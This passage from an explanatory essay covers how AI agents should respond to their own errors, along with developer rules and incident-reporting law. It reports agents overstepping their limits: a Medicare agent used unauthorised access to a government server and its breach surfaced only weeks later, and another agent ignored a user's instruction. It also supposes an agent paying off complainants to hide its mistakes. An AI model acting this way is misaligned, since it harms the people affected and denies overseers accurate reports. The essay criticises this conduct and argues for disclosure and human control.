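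Going further is risky because an unauthorised repair can cause more harm. The Medicare agent had left a test file on the government's server. If it had then recognised its mistake and deleted the file, it would have used its unauthorised access again and destroyed evidence that investigators needed. It should have left the file alone and told OpenAI exactly where it was.

**Restoring data.** The strongest argument for letting an agent restore what it deleted is speed. If it moves the wrong folder to the trash and notices a second later, making the user approve its return is pointless, because the agent already has the permission it needs, the user can easily reverse the result, and nobody else is affected. Recovering permanently deleted files, like Craig's, is riskier and should wait for the user's approval. If the user has told the agent to stop, as Summer Yue did, it should also stop making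 repairs. Yue had just watched the agent ignore an instruction and had no reason to trust it to choose a remedy.

**Spending money.** Shops often let clerks give small refunds without asking a manager, and could let an agent do the same. The customer with the late parcel shouldn't have to wait for a person to approve a postage refund that the shop's terms promise. But an agent can repeat a mistake much faster than a clerk. Before anyone noticed that it had misread a rule, it might pay thousands of customers who were owed nothing, and recovering the money would upset them. The shop therefore needs to limit the total the agent can pay out, as well as the size of each payment. An agent with a generous budget might also learn to pay complainants off before anyone looked into its errors, so every payment should appear in the record.

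**Contacting victims.** The Medicare case suggests that victims could hear sooner if agents contacted them directly, since an email from the agent in June would have arrived 12 weeks before OpenAI's. But the agent had just misjudged what it was allowed to do, and it would have been choosing who received a description of an unrepaired weakness in a government server. Agents can also get the facts wrong, reveal one customer's details to another, or write to the same person from ten sessions. Leila might also reasonably prefer to hear from a person.

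The case is simpler when the victim is already talking to the agent. Craig was entitled to know about his files immediately, and any delay would have made recovery harder. For other victims, the operator could approve the wording and recipients of routine notices in advance and set a deadline for decisions about unusual ones. If nobody responded by the deadline, the software would pass the entry to someone more senior. That would have put some pressure on OpenAI during the 29 days without leaving the decision to the agent.

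### When the operator wants silence

Suppose the travel company instructs its agent never to mention cancelled rooms. Some versions of this instruction are legitimate, since the company may want trained staff to handle complaints or need a day to check what happened. In those cases, the agent can tell Leila that it can't discuss the matter and give her the address of the complaints department.

The agent shouldn't tell her that the hotel cancelled the room, or that there's no record of her booking. It also shouldn't delete the entry or mark it closed. These acts would deceive her about what she's owed, and the company has no right to ask an agent or a clerk to do them. The agent can refuse and tell the operator why, and the refusal should go into the record.

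It is harder to say whether the agent should then tell Leila or a regulator on its own initiative. If it doesn't, she may never be paid, and an agent that knows this and carries on booking rooms is helping the company keep her money. But the agent may not know that the company has already posted a cheque, or it may be reading an entry that an attacker planted. If one model runs in thousands of companies and reports too readily, it would make false accusations in all of them. For a debt of £300, refusing to lie and keeping the record intact seems about right. If somebody's life were in danger, the agent should at least give the person it is talking to basic safety information, whatever the operator prefers.

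This leaves some victims without help, which is another reason for someone outside the company to hold a copy of the record.

### What developers tell their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should think and behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the consequences of its mistakes and take ownership of them, without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. The standards it sets for professional work include being honest about errors, staying within one's authority, and not deceiving third parties for an employer. Anthropic also asks Claude to report any rogue behaviour of its own to the people it answers to, even if they haven't asked. But for now it wants Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing to outsiders, because it doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough.

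OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, takes much the same position but says less about character. Under the December 2025 version, a model that has taken a harmful or unwanted action should tell the user, or others specified in its instructions, without being asked. It should stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and avoid side effects, especially irreversible ones. It must not take it upon itself to enforce law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism.

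Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, puts even more weight on human control. According to THE Journal that month, the draft ranks such control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task rather than work around the rules. On that principle, the Medicare agent should have reported that it couldn't find the figure for skin medicines. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

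All three companies would therefore have an agent avoid bold repairs, and Anthropic and OpenAI also want prompt disclosure. Neither Anthropic's document nor OpenAI's makes the model responsible for seeing that a victim is repaid after the session ends. Written rules also don't guarantee that an agent will follow them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a review weeks later, so either the agent didn't report it or nobody acted on the report.

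### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine violators since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines for the first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. But in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the rules for such systems until December 2027 or later, so this second duty will probably have little effect before then.

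California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act defines these incidents narrowly. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone is killed or injured. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely.

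The Medicare breach almost certainly didn't meet California's definition, because it injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. The EU's rules probably didn't cover it either, because the model was internal and the server was in Australia. The Australian government now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic told the October inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

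Such a law would have helped Services Australia because the victim in that case was part of the government. Under the European and Californian duties, reports go to officials, who may have no reason to pass them on. Even if the booking agent's mistake had been serious enough to report, the travel company or the model's developer could have met every deadline without telling Leila why she had lost her room.
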